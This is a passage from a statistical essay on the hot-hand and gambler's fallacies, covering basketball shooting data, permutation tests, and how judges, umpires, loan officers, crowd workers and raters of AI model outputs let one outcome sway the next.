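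Longer streaks make it much worse, because they are rare and the share then depends on a handful of flips. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated 100,000 sequences of 100 fair flips and got these averages:

| Streak length | Share of heads after a streak of heads | Gap between the shares after heads and after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | −1.0 points |
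| 2 | 48.4% | −3.2 points |
| 3 | 45.9% | −8.0 points |
| 4 | 41.0% | −17.7 points |

The gap is about twice the error in the share of heads after a streak of heads, because the share of heads after a streak of tails is too high by a similar amount.

### The Cornell shots again

A player who always has a 50% chance and takes 100 shots will therefore appear to shoot, on average, 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players shot about 4 points better after three hits. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's hit rate and number of shots, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 professional season shot 12 points better than the median one.

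One player never had a shot after three hits. With Miller and Sanjurjo's correction, 19 of the other 25 shot better after hits than after misses. The difference was significant at the 5% level for five of them, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such players.

Ritzwoller and Romano accept the correction but find the evidence for the hot hand fragile. Much of it comes from one man, labelled Shooter 109 in the data. He missed his first nine shots and soon afterwards made 16 out of 17. He then missed 15 out of 18 and made 16 in a row. Only about one in 10,000 random reorderings of his shots is as streaky. Of Ritzwoller and Romano's eight tests on the whole group, four were significant at the 5% level with him included and only one with him excluded.

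They also corrected for the number of players. If 26 players all shoot at random and each faces a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 74%. After the correction, Shooter 109 was the only player who stood out consistently. The five players who were significant before the correction are still more than chance would produce, but nobody can say with confidence which of the other four are really streaky.

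The experiment was also too small to show much about the rest. Ritzwoller and Romano consider a case in which half the players gain 3.8 points after a hit and lose 3.8 after a miss, which they regard as about the most that one could realistically expect. Their formula for the total number of shots needed is

N ≈ (2.49/(2 × ζ × ε))²

where ζ is the share of players who are streaky and ε is how far their hit rate moves each way. The 2.49 applies to a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With ζ = 0.5 and ε = 0.038, N is about 4,300. If the hit rate moves only after three hits or misses in a row, the number is four times as large, about 17,000. The Cornell players took about 2,500 shots, so the 1985 researchers had little chance of finding a realistic hot hand even if they had counted correctly.

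### Evidence from other shots

The professional league's annual three-point contest is convenient for studying the hot hand because players take 25 shots in a row with nobody guarding them. Koehler and Conley found no hot hand there in 2003, but they had only four years of data and used the biased count. Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years of data, with 33 players who had taken at least 100 shots. After the correction, these players' hit rate was 8 percentage points higher after three hits than after three misses, and the difference was statistically significant for eight individual players. Lantis and Nesson reanalysed the contest in 2024 and found the effect only among shots from the same location. Players finding their range at one spot would explain this better than players being hot in general.

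The correction can be larger than the measured effect. In a 2013 repeat of the Cornell experiment, Olympic players took only 40 shots each and shot about 2 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. With so few shots, the bias is about −20 points, so the corrected estimate is +18. Almost all of that figure comes from the correction, so it is weak evidence by itself. Two experiments with far more shots per player gave smaller corrected gaps of 7 and 4 points.

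In a later paper, *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) acknowledged that the case against the 1985 result had rested largely on one statistic and on too little data to test individual players. They analysed four controlled shooting experiments, including sessions with the same players up to six months apart. In the preprint, they report strong evidence of hot-hand shooting in every dataset, though its strength depends on the test. Ritzwoller and Romano cite one pooled test from an earlier version that gave a p-value of 0.34 for six former college players.

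Free throws provide much larger samples, but pooling them across players can create the appearance of streaks. If one player makes 90% of free throws and another makes 50%, all throws are independent, and each player contributes the same number of pairs of consecutive throws, the pooled success rate is (0.9² + 0.5²)/(0.9 + 0.5) = 76% after a hit and (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.5) = 57% after a miss. This 19-point gap appears although neither player is streaky, because a hit makes it more likely that the better player is throwing. A log that mixes easy and hard prompts can show the same false streaks if prompts of similar difficulty appear next to each other.

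Jeremy Arkes allowed for differences between players in a 2010 study of a full professional season. According to the review *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), he found that making one free throw raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. *How to build your latent Markov model* (2024) treats form as a hidden quantity that drifts over time, and fits this model to seven-metre throws in handball, which resemble penalty kicks. Form lasted long enough to suggest a hot hand, but the paper describes the evidence overall as mixed.

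Other studies have found a small hot-hand effect or none. Pelechrinis and Winston concluded in 2022 that only a few basketball players show a hot hand, and it tends to be small. A 2026 study of online chess found none. The results from free throws and three-point contests make it hard to deny that some shooters are sometimes streaky, but they give no reason to expect large streaks everywhere.

### Being right about streaks but wrong about their size

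Fans can be right that streaks exist and still exaggerate them. In *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) argued that two of the three main findings from 1985 still hold: people see a hot hand even in completely random sequences, and fans think the effect is much larger than it is. The third finding, that there is no effect, does not hold.

The survey gives some support for this. Fans expected players to make their second free throw 8 percentage points more often after a hit than after a miss, while Arkes found a gap of 2 to 3 points. For ordinary shots, fans expected a gap of 19 points after a single hit or miss, but the corrected gap among the Cornell players was only about 5 points, even after two hits or misses in a row.

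Miller and Sanjurjo reply that such measurements understate the hot hand, because a player can hit a shot without being hot. Suppose a player has long spells with a 60% chance of hitting and equally long spells with a 40% chance. A hit raises the probability that the player is in a 60% spell from 50% to 60%, so the chance of hitting the next shot is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. After a miss, it is 48%. The measured gap is therefore 4 percentage points, although the player's true chance of hitting differs by 20 points between spells. Even comparing shots after three hits with shots after three misses gives a gap of only about 11 points.

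This is a good reason to think that hot spells are stronger than the raw gaps suggest, but it doesn't justify the fans' estimates. The survey asked about the shot after a hit, which this player would make 52% of the time. A fan who knew the player's hit rate in each kind of spell, but treated one hit as proof of a good spell, would say 60%. The average answer in the survey was 61%. A rater could make the same mistake by treating a model's single failure as proof of a bad spell.

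Ritzwoller and Romano also doubt the survey, since it concerned imaginary players and its wording may have suggested that streaks matter. Better evidence shows that people can detect some streakiness. Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets from the Cornell experiment and found that players hit about 7 percentage points more often when the bettor had predicted a hit. In another study, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each improves after three hits, and the rankings correlated at 0.60 with the actual improvements in an experiment the players hadn't watched. But players could rank their teammates correctly and still misjudge the size of the improvements.

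Ritzwoller and Romano found no study that directly compared how large people expect the hot-hand effect to be with how large it is. They suggest asking an observer to state the probability of a hit before every shot and paying them for accuracy. Researchers could do the same with people who watch a model answer questions.

### Comparing a log with shuffled copies

A permutation test can check whether a model's successes or a rater's labels cluster by comparing the sequence with shuffled copies of itself, which avoids the bias without a formula. If the outcomes are independent and the success rate stays the same, every order of those outcomes is equally likely, so the real order should look like a typical shuffle. The copies have the same length and number of successes as the original, so a biased statistic is equally biased in all of them. Ritzwoller and Romano prove that only permutation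 tests have exactly the intended false-alarm rate whatever the success rate is.

The idea goes back at least to an experiment that Ronald Fisher described in 1935 (retold in *Randomization Inference*, Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024). A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone who was guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

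For a log of AI outputs, suppose that a model answers 20 prompts of similar difficulty in separate conversations, with 14 successes (S) and 6 failures (F):

SSSSS FFF SSSSSS F SSS FF

The log looks streaky because half of the failures came in a single run and two more came at the end. It has six runs, and the outcome changes at only 5 of the 19 steps, an alternation rate of 0.26. Fewer runs mean more clustering, so we can test whether the log is streakier than chance by checking how often a shuffled copy has six runs or fewer.

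There are 38,760 ways to arrange 14 successes and 6 failures. The number of arrangements with each small number of runs is:

| Runs | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 130 |
| 5 | 520 |
| 6 | 1,560 |

For example, the 18 arrangements with three runs consist of 13 ways to split the successes around one block of failures and 5 ways to split the failures around one block of successes. The counts in the table add up to 2,230, so the p-value is 2,230/38,760, or 0.058. If the model's successes and failures were independent, about one log in 17 would look at least this streaky, so this log is weak evidence of clustering.

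A fair coin is the wrong comparison for this log because a sequence that is mostly successes has fewer opportunities to change. The shuffled copies change 8.4 times on average in 19 steps, a rate of 0.44. Comparing the log with a fair coin would lead to a different conclusion, because five or fewer changes have a probability of only 0.032 if each step has a 50% chance of a change.

For longer logs there are too many arrangements to count, and a program can draw a few thousand shuffles at random instead. The p-value is then

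p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as streaky as the log)/(1 + number of shuffles)

The ones count the original order, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the p-value remains valid when the original is included. Of 9,999 shuffles of the example, about 575 would have six runs or fewer.

The analyst should choose the statistic before looking at the log. On the same Cornell shots, Ritzwoller and Romano's eight group tests gave p-values from 0.004 to 0.30, so anyone who tries several statistics and reports the lowest p-value will find streaks too often. When prompts differ in difficulty, the program should shuffle outcomes only among prompts of similar difficulty, much as Ritzwoller and Romano shuffle each player's shots separately. Even then, a low p-value is evidence that the order isn't random, but it doesn't show whether the model changed,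 an outage occurred, or some answers influenced others.

The test also works on a rater's pass and fail labels if the answers appeared in random order. Otherwise the labels may cluster because the good answers did. A rater who believes that a failure is due after several passes would switch labels too often, so the analyst should also count the shuffles with at least as many runs as the real sequence. With 14 passes and 6 fails, the maximum is 13 runs, which occurs when every fail stands alone between passes. This happens in 1,716 of the 38,760 arrangements, or 4.4%. About 11% of arrangements have 12 or more runs.

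Short logs can rarely provide strong evidence of streaks. Three successes followed by three failures is as clustered as six outcomes can be, but 2 of the 20 possible orders are equally clustered, so the p-value is 0.1. Suppose a model succeeds half the time overall, but 60% of the time after a success and 40% of the time after a failure. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, an analyst needs about 155 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting this pattern. If the rates are 55% and 45%, the analyst needs about 620.

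## Whether people treat an AI model as dice or as a player

Raters usually judge streaks by intuition rather than with a permutation test, and their intuition depends on what they think produced the outcomes. People tend to expect a streak to end if it comes from a coin or a roulette wheel, and to continue if it comes from a skilled person. A language model resembles both, because software draws its answers at random, but the answers read like a person's and some models are better than others.

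### Devices and people

People can expect a streak of chance outcomes to end while expecting their own streak of correct guesses to continue. In an experiment published in 2004, psychologists had 32 students in London predict 200 spins of a computerised roulette wheel with two equally likely colors and state their confidence before each spin. The longer a color's streak, the less often the students picked that color. But their confidence generally rose after a run of correct predictions and fell after a run of wrong ones. Both reactions were mistaken, because any prediction about a fair wheel has a 50% chance of being right. The students apparently attributed the colors to a machine but the correct predictions to themselves.

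The same psychologists showed students sequences of 21 symbols and asked which of two sources had produced each one, such as a basketball player's shots or a coin. The students mostly assigned streaky sequences to the player and sequences with frequent switches to the coin. The psychologists attributed this to experience. Human performance often comes in streaks, while many things in nature run out. For example, the longer a goods train has been passing, the more likely the next wagon is to be the last.

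Intention also seems to matter. Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010) found that people are more likely to expect a streak to continue when the process behind it seems intentional and directed at a goal (cited in Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025, *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*). The effect of intention is hard to separate from those of skill and randomness, because a basketball player has both skill and a goal and a roulette wheel has neither.

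The division into devices and people is also too simple. Fischer and Savranevski (2015), in *Extending the two faces of subjective randomness*, asked people what might have produced various sequences and found four kinds of answer, including chance mechanisms and human performance. And people don't always expect a device to switch outcomes after a run. When Rao and Hastie withheld the base rate, people expected runs to continue even from a bingo cage.

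### The same record from three sources

Herold and his colleagues tested whether people treat an AI model more like dice or more like a human forecaster. In April and May 2025, they recruited 900 people online and showed each of them 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. They told one group that AI models had produced the sequences by predicting whether share prices would rise or fall, and a second group that human forecasters had made the predictions. They told a third group that the outcomes came from dice, with any roll above an unknown number counting as a success. That number stayed the same within a sequence but could differ between sequences.

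All three groups saw the same sequences. This required no deception, because the researchers had collected real predictions from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and online participants, simulated the dice rolls, and then picked sequences that suited the comparison. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. They earned £0.75 if one randomly chosen decision was right. As planned, the researchers dropped the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, which left 810.

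The sequences came in matched pairs. The researchers compared each sequence with its opposite, with successes and failures swapped, to measure how people react to the success rate. For example, 11110101 has six successes and its opposite, 00001010, has two. Someone who counts on success after every mostly successful sequence and never after its opposite scores 1, and someone who ignores the record scores 0. The researchers also compared sequences with the same outcomes in reverse order, such as 10101111 and 11110101, to measure how people react to timing. A negative timing score means that people counted on success less often when the successes had come late, so they expected a reversal.

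| Supposed source | People analysed | Reaction to more successes | Reaction to later successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 275 | 0.296 | −0.136 |
| AI | 274 | 0.560 | near zero |
| Human | 261 | 0.608 | near zero |

People treated the AI much more like a human forecaster than dice. When scored on their reaction to more successes, the AI group fell about 85% of the way from the dice group to the human group. The median participant in every group counted on success 12 times out of 24, so the label did not make people more trusting or suspicious overall.

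Neither the AI group nor the human group expected a late streak to continue, although the older experiments would suggest that people expect this of a human forecaster. Both groups based their decisions on the number of successes and paid little attention to when they occurred. People therefore seem to have treated the record as evidence of skill, and there is no sign that they thought an AI or a person could temporarily become better at forecasting.

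Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", with some intentions of its own, but they did not measure whether participants attributed intentions to it. The task also differed between the dice and the other two sources. Predicting share prices sounds like a skill, unlike rolling dice, so participants may simply have thought that forecasters vary in ability, whether human or AI. A fourth group that saw predictions from a simple mechanical formula would help to separate the two explanations, and Herold and colleagues suggest testing transparent statistical models in future work.

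### Is AI different from a human forecaster?

The researchers' two analyses gave different results on whether people react less to an AI's success rate than to a human's. The simpler analysis averaged each participant's reactions over the 12 mirror-image pairs, then used a Mann-Whitney test to check whether one group's averages tended to rank higher than the other's. The difference between 0.560 and 0.608 was not significant (p ≈ 0.19).

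The other analysis is a logistic regression on all 19,440 decisions, 24 from each person. A majority of successes multiplied the odds that someone counted on the next outcome by about 14 for AI and 19 for humans, compared with 3.6 for dice. The difference between AI and humans had a p-value below 0.001.

The two analyses give similar estimates of the difference, about 5 percentage points, but different levels of certainty. The regression gives each person a separate baseline, to allow for people who count on success more often in general. But it assumes that everyone in a group reacts equally strongly to a good record, which is unlikely. If someone in the AI group ignores the record, all 24 of that person's decisions reflect the same habit, but the regression treats them as largely separate evidence about how people react to AI, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. A regression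 that also let the strength of the reaction vary from person to person would avoid this problem.

The simple test has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a small difference. Herold and colleagues calculated its power in *Belief reactions to sequential AI predictions* (2025), the plan they registered before the experiment. With 300 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if a random member of one group reacted more strongly than a random member of the other 56.6% of the time. It could easily miss a smaller difference, so the evidence leaves open whether people react slightly less to an AI's record than to a human's.

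The regression also shows a small reversal effect for AI. When the successes came late, the odds that people counted on another one fell by about 18%. Someone who would otherwise count on success 80% of the time would do so about 3 percentage points less often. The effect was stronger for sequences that ended in a streak of at least four successes. The estimates for human forecasters were similar, so the effect is hardly evidence that people see AI as partly a device. The p-values, below 0.01 for late successes and below 0.05 for streaks, are probably too low for the same reason as before.

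### The right reaction to six successes in eight

None of this shows that people were wrong to react to the success rate. If they don't know the rate, a good record should raise their estimate of it. Suppose that a person at first considers every success rate p between 0 and 1 equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After s successes in n independent tries, each rate has a weight proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average rate under these weights is

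(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The formula gives an estimate of 0.70 after six successes in eight and 0.30 after two. It doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes, so 10101111 and 11110101 lead to the same estimate.

The dice give almost the same answer. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to six, a roll beats it with a probability of 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 or 0. After six successes in eight rolls, weighting these probabilities by how well each explains the results gives about a 70% chance of another success. People in the dice group should therefore have expected another success after nearly every sequence with mostly successes. But they reacted to the success rate only half as strongly as the other groups, and they also expected successes late in a sequence to be followed by failure, although the threshold was fixed within each sequence. So the dice group made the clearest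 errors. In an exploratory analysis, members of this group who did better on questions about probability and reasoning reacted to the success rate more like the other two groups.

It is harder to say how strongly people should react to forecasters. Share prices are difficult to predict, so someone might reasonably start out fairly sure that any forecaster is right about half the time. A person with a uniform prior reasons as if they had already seen one success and one failure. A person as confident as if they had already seen 50 of each would raise their estimate only to 56/108, or 52%, after six successes in eight forecasts. Both should expect the next forecast to succeed, so a yes-or-no decision can't be used to distinguish a small change of mind from an excessive one.

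The researchers did not measure how accurate the participants' beliefs were, and the participants' scores can't be used to measure it because they depended on which outcomes the researchers used. Many of the sequences had occurred more than once with different ninth outcomes, so the researchers could make the most popular answers mostly right for half of the participants and mostly wrong for the other half. In the AI group, participants in the first half averaged about 16 correct decisions out of 24, and those in the second half averaged 8.

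A model that answers the same kind of prompt in separate conversations is much like the dice with the unknown threshold. Its success rate is fixed but unknown to the rater, who should count the successes and ignore their order. How far the estimate should move depends on how much the rater has already seen. For a newcomer with a uniform prior, three failures lower the estimate from 50% to 20%. For a rater who has already seen 70 good answers out of 100, they should lower it only from 69.6% (71/102) to 67.6% (71/105). Within one conversation, however, the rater should give recent failures more weight, because they can cause further ones.

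People in the experiment saw only the words "success" and "failure" and never read or rated an answer. A rater who can check an answer does not have to rely on the model's record.

### Failures on easy questions

Raters also see which question the model got wrong, and people learn more from some failures than from others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI's performance by what humans find easy or difficult. They call this "human projection" ("performance anthropomorphism" in an earlier version).

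Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 80% and 20%. A failure on an easy question is ten times as likely for the weak student (20% against 2%), while a failure on a hard question is only twice as likely (80% against 40%). So it makes sense to be more alarmed when a person fails an easy question. But suppose a good AI model gets 85% of questions right and a poor one 60%, however hard people find them. Every failure is then about 2.7 times as likely for the poor model (40% against 15%). Someone who thinks of the model as a student will overreact to failures on easy questions and underreact to failures on hard ones.

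Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT's performance on 414 school mathematics questions with people's predictions of it. They measured difficulty by the share of people who got each question wrong. The version they tested in 2023 got 82% right, and its success was unrelated to difficulty. The 911 people who made predictions expected it to get 80% right on average, but they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest.

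People also revised their predictions as the theory implies, lowering their expectations more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and raising them more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one. For the AI, the difficulty of the question mattered more after successes than after failures. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but the experiment is mainly evidence about how people learn.

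Practice did not remove the problem. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a question to a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard questions. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

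A field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot for parents, gives more direct evidence of how people react to text. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. The less understandable mistakes reduced people's expectations of the chatbot by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw these mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

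People form beliefs about what others know by interacting with them, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT examined how this carries over to language models. Dreyfuss and Raux summarise the results as showing that people generalise from mathematics to physics but not to literature, and that their predictions can be inaccurate, especially for larger models.

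A rater who watches one model for an afternoon may think much less of it after three failures on simple arithmetic than after three on tax law. That is reasonable if the model has weaknesses like a person's. If it doesn't, the rater's opinion will depend too much on which prompts happened to come up during a run of bad luck.

### Learning from lucky guesses

People also draw conclusions from their own luck. After 24 decisions, participants in Herold and colleagues' study learned how many they had got right, then chose an AI or a human source for one more sequence. In the AI group, 65% of those who had received favorable outcomes chose AI again, compared with 47% of the others. In the human group, 25% of those with favorable outcomes chose a human again, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers had assigned the favorable outcomes at random, so many people were judging the source by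 a score that depended heavily on luck. The effect of the feedback did not differ significantly between the two groups.

*People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025) reports five experiments on this kind of learning, with more than 12,000 people. Participants predicted five tosses of a fair coin, either real or virtual. About 31 in 1,000 people get all five right by luck, and as many get all five wrong. Participants then said how many of another 20 tosses they expected to predict correctly. In some experiments, they did so after a second round of five tosses.

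The right answer is 10, however lucky someone has been, but each additional correct guess raised the average answer by 0.67 to 1.20. The increase was still 0.51 to 0.62 among participants who answered all four questions on a probability test correctly. In one experiment, people also wrote advice on how to predict coin tosses, and the luckier they had been, the more confident they were that their advice would help someone else.

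Bad luck had a larger effect than good luck. The unluckiest participants expected to score well below 10, while the luckiest usually expected to score only slightly above it. The difference was greater with the virtual coin. People who did extremely well or badly with that coin were also more likely to doubt that it was random, a pattern that did not appear with a real coin. A language model's random draws are as hidden from the rater as a virtual coin's, so an unlucky rater may well doubt that they are random.

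People who made no predictions and were paid for heads reacted similarly. For each additional head in five tosses, they expected 0.87 more heads in the next 20. Someone with no idea how the coin was weighted should have expected 20/7, or about 2.9, more heads, and someone certain that it was fair should not have changed their estimate. People's answers suggest that they thought the coin was probably fair but weren't certain. Yet Roberts and colleagues also found the gambler's fallacy in participants' predictions from one toss to the next.

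After several failures, a rater may hold the same two beliefs about a model, thinking both that it is worse than it seemed and that its next answer is due to be good. These beliefs would pull the ratings in opposite directions, so an average over many ratings could hide both. Telling raters that models draw answers at random probably wouldn't prevent this, since everyone in these experiments knew they were predicting coin tosses.

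### What guessing would achieve

To judge a model's record, a rater also needs to know how often guessing would succeed. In *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) presented 1,387 people in China and the United States with methods whose success rate by chance is known, such as ways of predicting the sex of an unborn child, which a guess gets right about half the time. Many participants underestimated how often a guess succeeds. Others knew the figure but often didn't use it as a baseline when evaluating an expert's predictions. Either mistake can make a method that does no better than guessing seem to work.

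Suppose a rater wants to know whether a model understands a subject or is only guessing. If a model that understands the subject gets 90% of questions right, it will answer three in a row correctly 73% of the time (0.9³). A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will do so 12.5% of the time, so three correct answers favor understanding by about 6 to 1. With four options per question, a guesser will do so only 1.6% of the time, and the ratio is about 47 to 1. A rater who neglects chance will be too impressed by three correct yes-or-no answers.

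A longer record can mislead in the same way. If a model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows only 20% of the answers and gets half of the other 80% right by guessing. This is less of a problem with open-ended prompts, since a random guess at a drug dose is almost never right.

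## How one rating affects the next

In most of the experiments described so far, people predicted an outcome before they could see it. People who decide a series of cases with the facts in front of them also seem to let each decision influence the next.

Researchers use autocorrelation to measure how much a rating depends on the one before it, after accounting for the quality of the items. Autocorrelation is negative if people tend to reverse their last rating and positive if they tend to repeat it.

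### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for autocorrelation among US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. For each group they fitted the equation

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁Y(t−1) + controls + error

where Y(t) is 1 for a favorable decision and 0 for an unfavorable one. If cases arrive in random order and only their merits count, β₁ should be zero. A β₁ of −0.03 means that a favorable decision lowers the chance of another by 3 percentage points.

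Pooling lenient and strict judges would create false streaks, as pooling good and bad free-throw shooters does. Subtracting each judge's average would overcorrect, for much the same reason that hit rates after a streak come out too low. The researchers instead controlled for the judge's average over all other decisions and for how many of the judge's last five decisions were grants.

Asylum courts assign cases to their judges at random, and the judges hear them in order of arrival. Strong or weak claims can still arrive close together, so the researchers also controlled for recent decisions by other judges in the same court. Across 150,357 decisions by 357 judges, granting one claim lowered the chance that the judge would grant the next by only 0.5 percentage points, which was not significant at the 5% level. But many judges grant or deny nearly every claim from certain nationalities, so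 the order of cases can have little effect on those decisions. The drop grew to 3.3 points when the researchers left out these cases and compared only cases heard on the same day and of the same type (applicants who came forward themselves, or applicants who sought asylum to avoid deportation). The larger figure therefore describes only about 24,000 of the decisions, and there is no way to tell which of those were wrong.

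In an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 188 loan officers reviewed real past applications, six per session. The researchers knew how each loan had turned out, so they could tell which decisions were right. One group earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. These officers were 8.1 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had just approved one. Officers whose pay depended on accuracy showed no clear effect.

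The loan experiment had a flaw. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the next loan was good 60% of the time after a good loan and 80% of the time after a bad one. An officer who noticed this would have been right to expect reversals. But the officers were told that the files were drawn at random from a large pool, and those with the most to gain from noticing the pattern reversed their decisions least. Controlling for the true quality of each loan reduced the drop only from 8.1 to 7.1 points.

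In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. Cameras record where each pitch went. Chen and colleagues controlled for each pitch's location, speed and spin, and for the state of the game, so any remaining effect of the previous call is a mistake. In about 900,000 pairs of consecutive calls, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling a strike than after calling a ball.

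| Decision-makers | Drop after one favorable decision | Drop after two, compared with two unfavorable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges (same day, same type of case) | 3.3 points | 5.5 points |
| Loan officers | 8.1 points with flat pay, near zero with pay for accuracy | 7.5 points across all pay schemes |
| Umpires (consecutive calls) | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

The last column makes streaks look more important than they are. Umpires who had called a ball and then a strike were 1.9 points less likely to call another strike than umpires who had called two balls. The difference between that and the 2.1-point drop after two strikes could easily be due to chance. Most of the effect came from the last call alone, although a larger sample, which included calls separated by a swing, showed a small extra effect of the earlier call.

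### What weakens the effect

The evidence on incentives is the most convincing because the experimenters assigned the pay schemes at random. But paying for accuracy did not remove the effect for everyone. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans, the drop was 22.5 points with flat pay and about 5 points with the other two schemes.

Experience also reduces the drop. It was 4.8 points for asylum judges with less than about eight years on the bench and 1.6 points for the rest, and individual judges improved over time. For loan officers, the drop was 12.7 points when they spent one minute on a file and about 3 points when they spent three. But officers chose how long to spend, so careful officers may differ in other ways. Time between cases has a less certain effect. Among judges, the drop was larger for cases on the same day than for cases a day apart, but the difference was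 not significant. Among umpires, the effect was clearly weaker when the batter swung at a pitch between the two calls.

A previous call affects the next one much more when the case is unclear. When a pitch passed within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone, a previous strike lowered the chance of another by 3.5 percentage points. For obvious pitches, the drop was 0.2 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues explain this with an extension of Rabin's urn model, in which a person combines an expectation with evidence from the case. Suppose a rater thinks that half of a model's dose calculations are right, but the gambler's fallacy lowers this to 43% after a right answer and raises it to 57% after a wrong one. A quick look at the next answer gives weak evidence, 1.2 to 1, that it is right. The rater's final estimate is then about 48% after a right answer and 61% after a wrong one, so the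 rater fails the answer in the first case and passes the same answer in the second. If the rater does the calculation and gets evidence of 50 to 1, the estimates are 97% and 99%, and the rater passes the answer either way. An experienced or well-paid rater may therefore hold the same mistaken belief but make fewer mistakes because they have better evidence.

### Expecting a change or comparing with the last case

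People might also reverse themselves because of a contrast effect, in which an item seems better after a bad one and worse after a good one. After a strong case, the gambler's fallacy makes a person expect a weaker one before seeing it, whereas a contrast effect makes the next case look weaker by comparison only once the person sees it. Chen and colleagues favor the gambler's fallacy but say they cannot rule out contrast.

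They have better evidence against other explanations. A judge with a private quota should care how many of the last two applicants received asylum, but not which of them did. Judges and umpires, however, reacted more to the latest decision. Loan officers did not, and if anything reacted more to the earlier one, but this difference disappeared among officers with moderate approval rates. Umpires also reversed themselves more after correct calls (1.8 points) than after incorrect ones (0.7 points), which is evidence against the explanation that they were making up for bad calls.

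If contrast affects decisions, an excellent case should make the next one look worse than a case that barely succeeded would. To test this, the researchers estimated the quality of each asylum case from its characteristics and used the loan officers' own quality scores for the loans. After accounting for the previous decision, they found that the previous case's quality did not reliably predict the next decision. This favors a simple version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people count only successes and failures.

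The test is weak, though, because a judge's decision may be a better guide to how strong the case seemed than a statistical estimate is. The apparent effect of the decision could therefore be a contrast effect. An effect of quality wouldn't have proved contrast either, since someone who commits the gambler's fallacy may react more strongly when surer that the last case was good. Umpires were more likely to reverse themselves after an obvious call than after a doubtful one, which fits both explanations. An expectation can even produce contrast, if a judge who expects a weak case then sees weaknesses in it. The cause of these well-established reversals is therefore still uncertain.

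### Crowd workers

Annotation is closer to rating AI outputs. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed labels from online workers with a similar equation:

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁Y(t−1) + β₂Gold(t) + error

Gold(t) is an expert's label for the same item, or for translations the average score from at least 15 good workers.

Two of the tasks had yes-or-no answers. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events came first. For these tasks the researchers used the logistic version of the equation, which predicts the odds of a label, and controlled for how often each worker used that label. Neither task showed a significant effect with all workers included. When the researchers removed workers who had given every item on a sheet the same label, β₁ was −0.192 for the sentence task and −0.511 for the event task. A worker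 with an even chance of saying yes would have about a 45% chance after saying yes to the previous item in the sentence task, and about 38% in the event task. These reversals were larger than the umpires'.

Translation scores showed the opposite pattern. Workers rated each translation on a 100-point sliding scale, and a high score made another high score slightly more likely. The coefficient was 0.030 for good workers and 0.192 for workers rejected by quality checks. This could be assimilation, in which a rating shifts towards the previous one. For instance, a person might start from the last score and adjust it too little. In another dataset, workers rated headlines for several emotions, and good workers showed no significant effect. Mathur and colleagues note that six other ratings came between consecutive ratings of the same emotion.

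### Could the method have produced these results?

Removing workers who never changed their label also removes the longest runs, and this alone can create negative autocorrelation. Suppose each worker labels ten items independently, with an 80% chance of saying yes to each. About 11% of workers will say yes to all ten. Once they are removed, the log-odds of a yes are about 0.18 lower after a yes than after a no, even though no label affected another. If workers say yes half the time, the difference is only 0.01.

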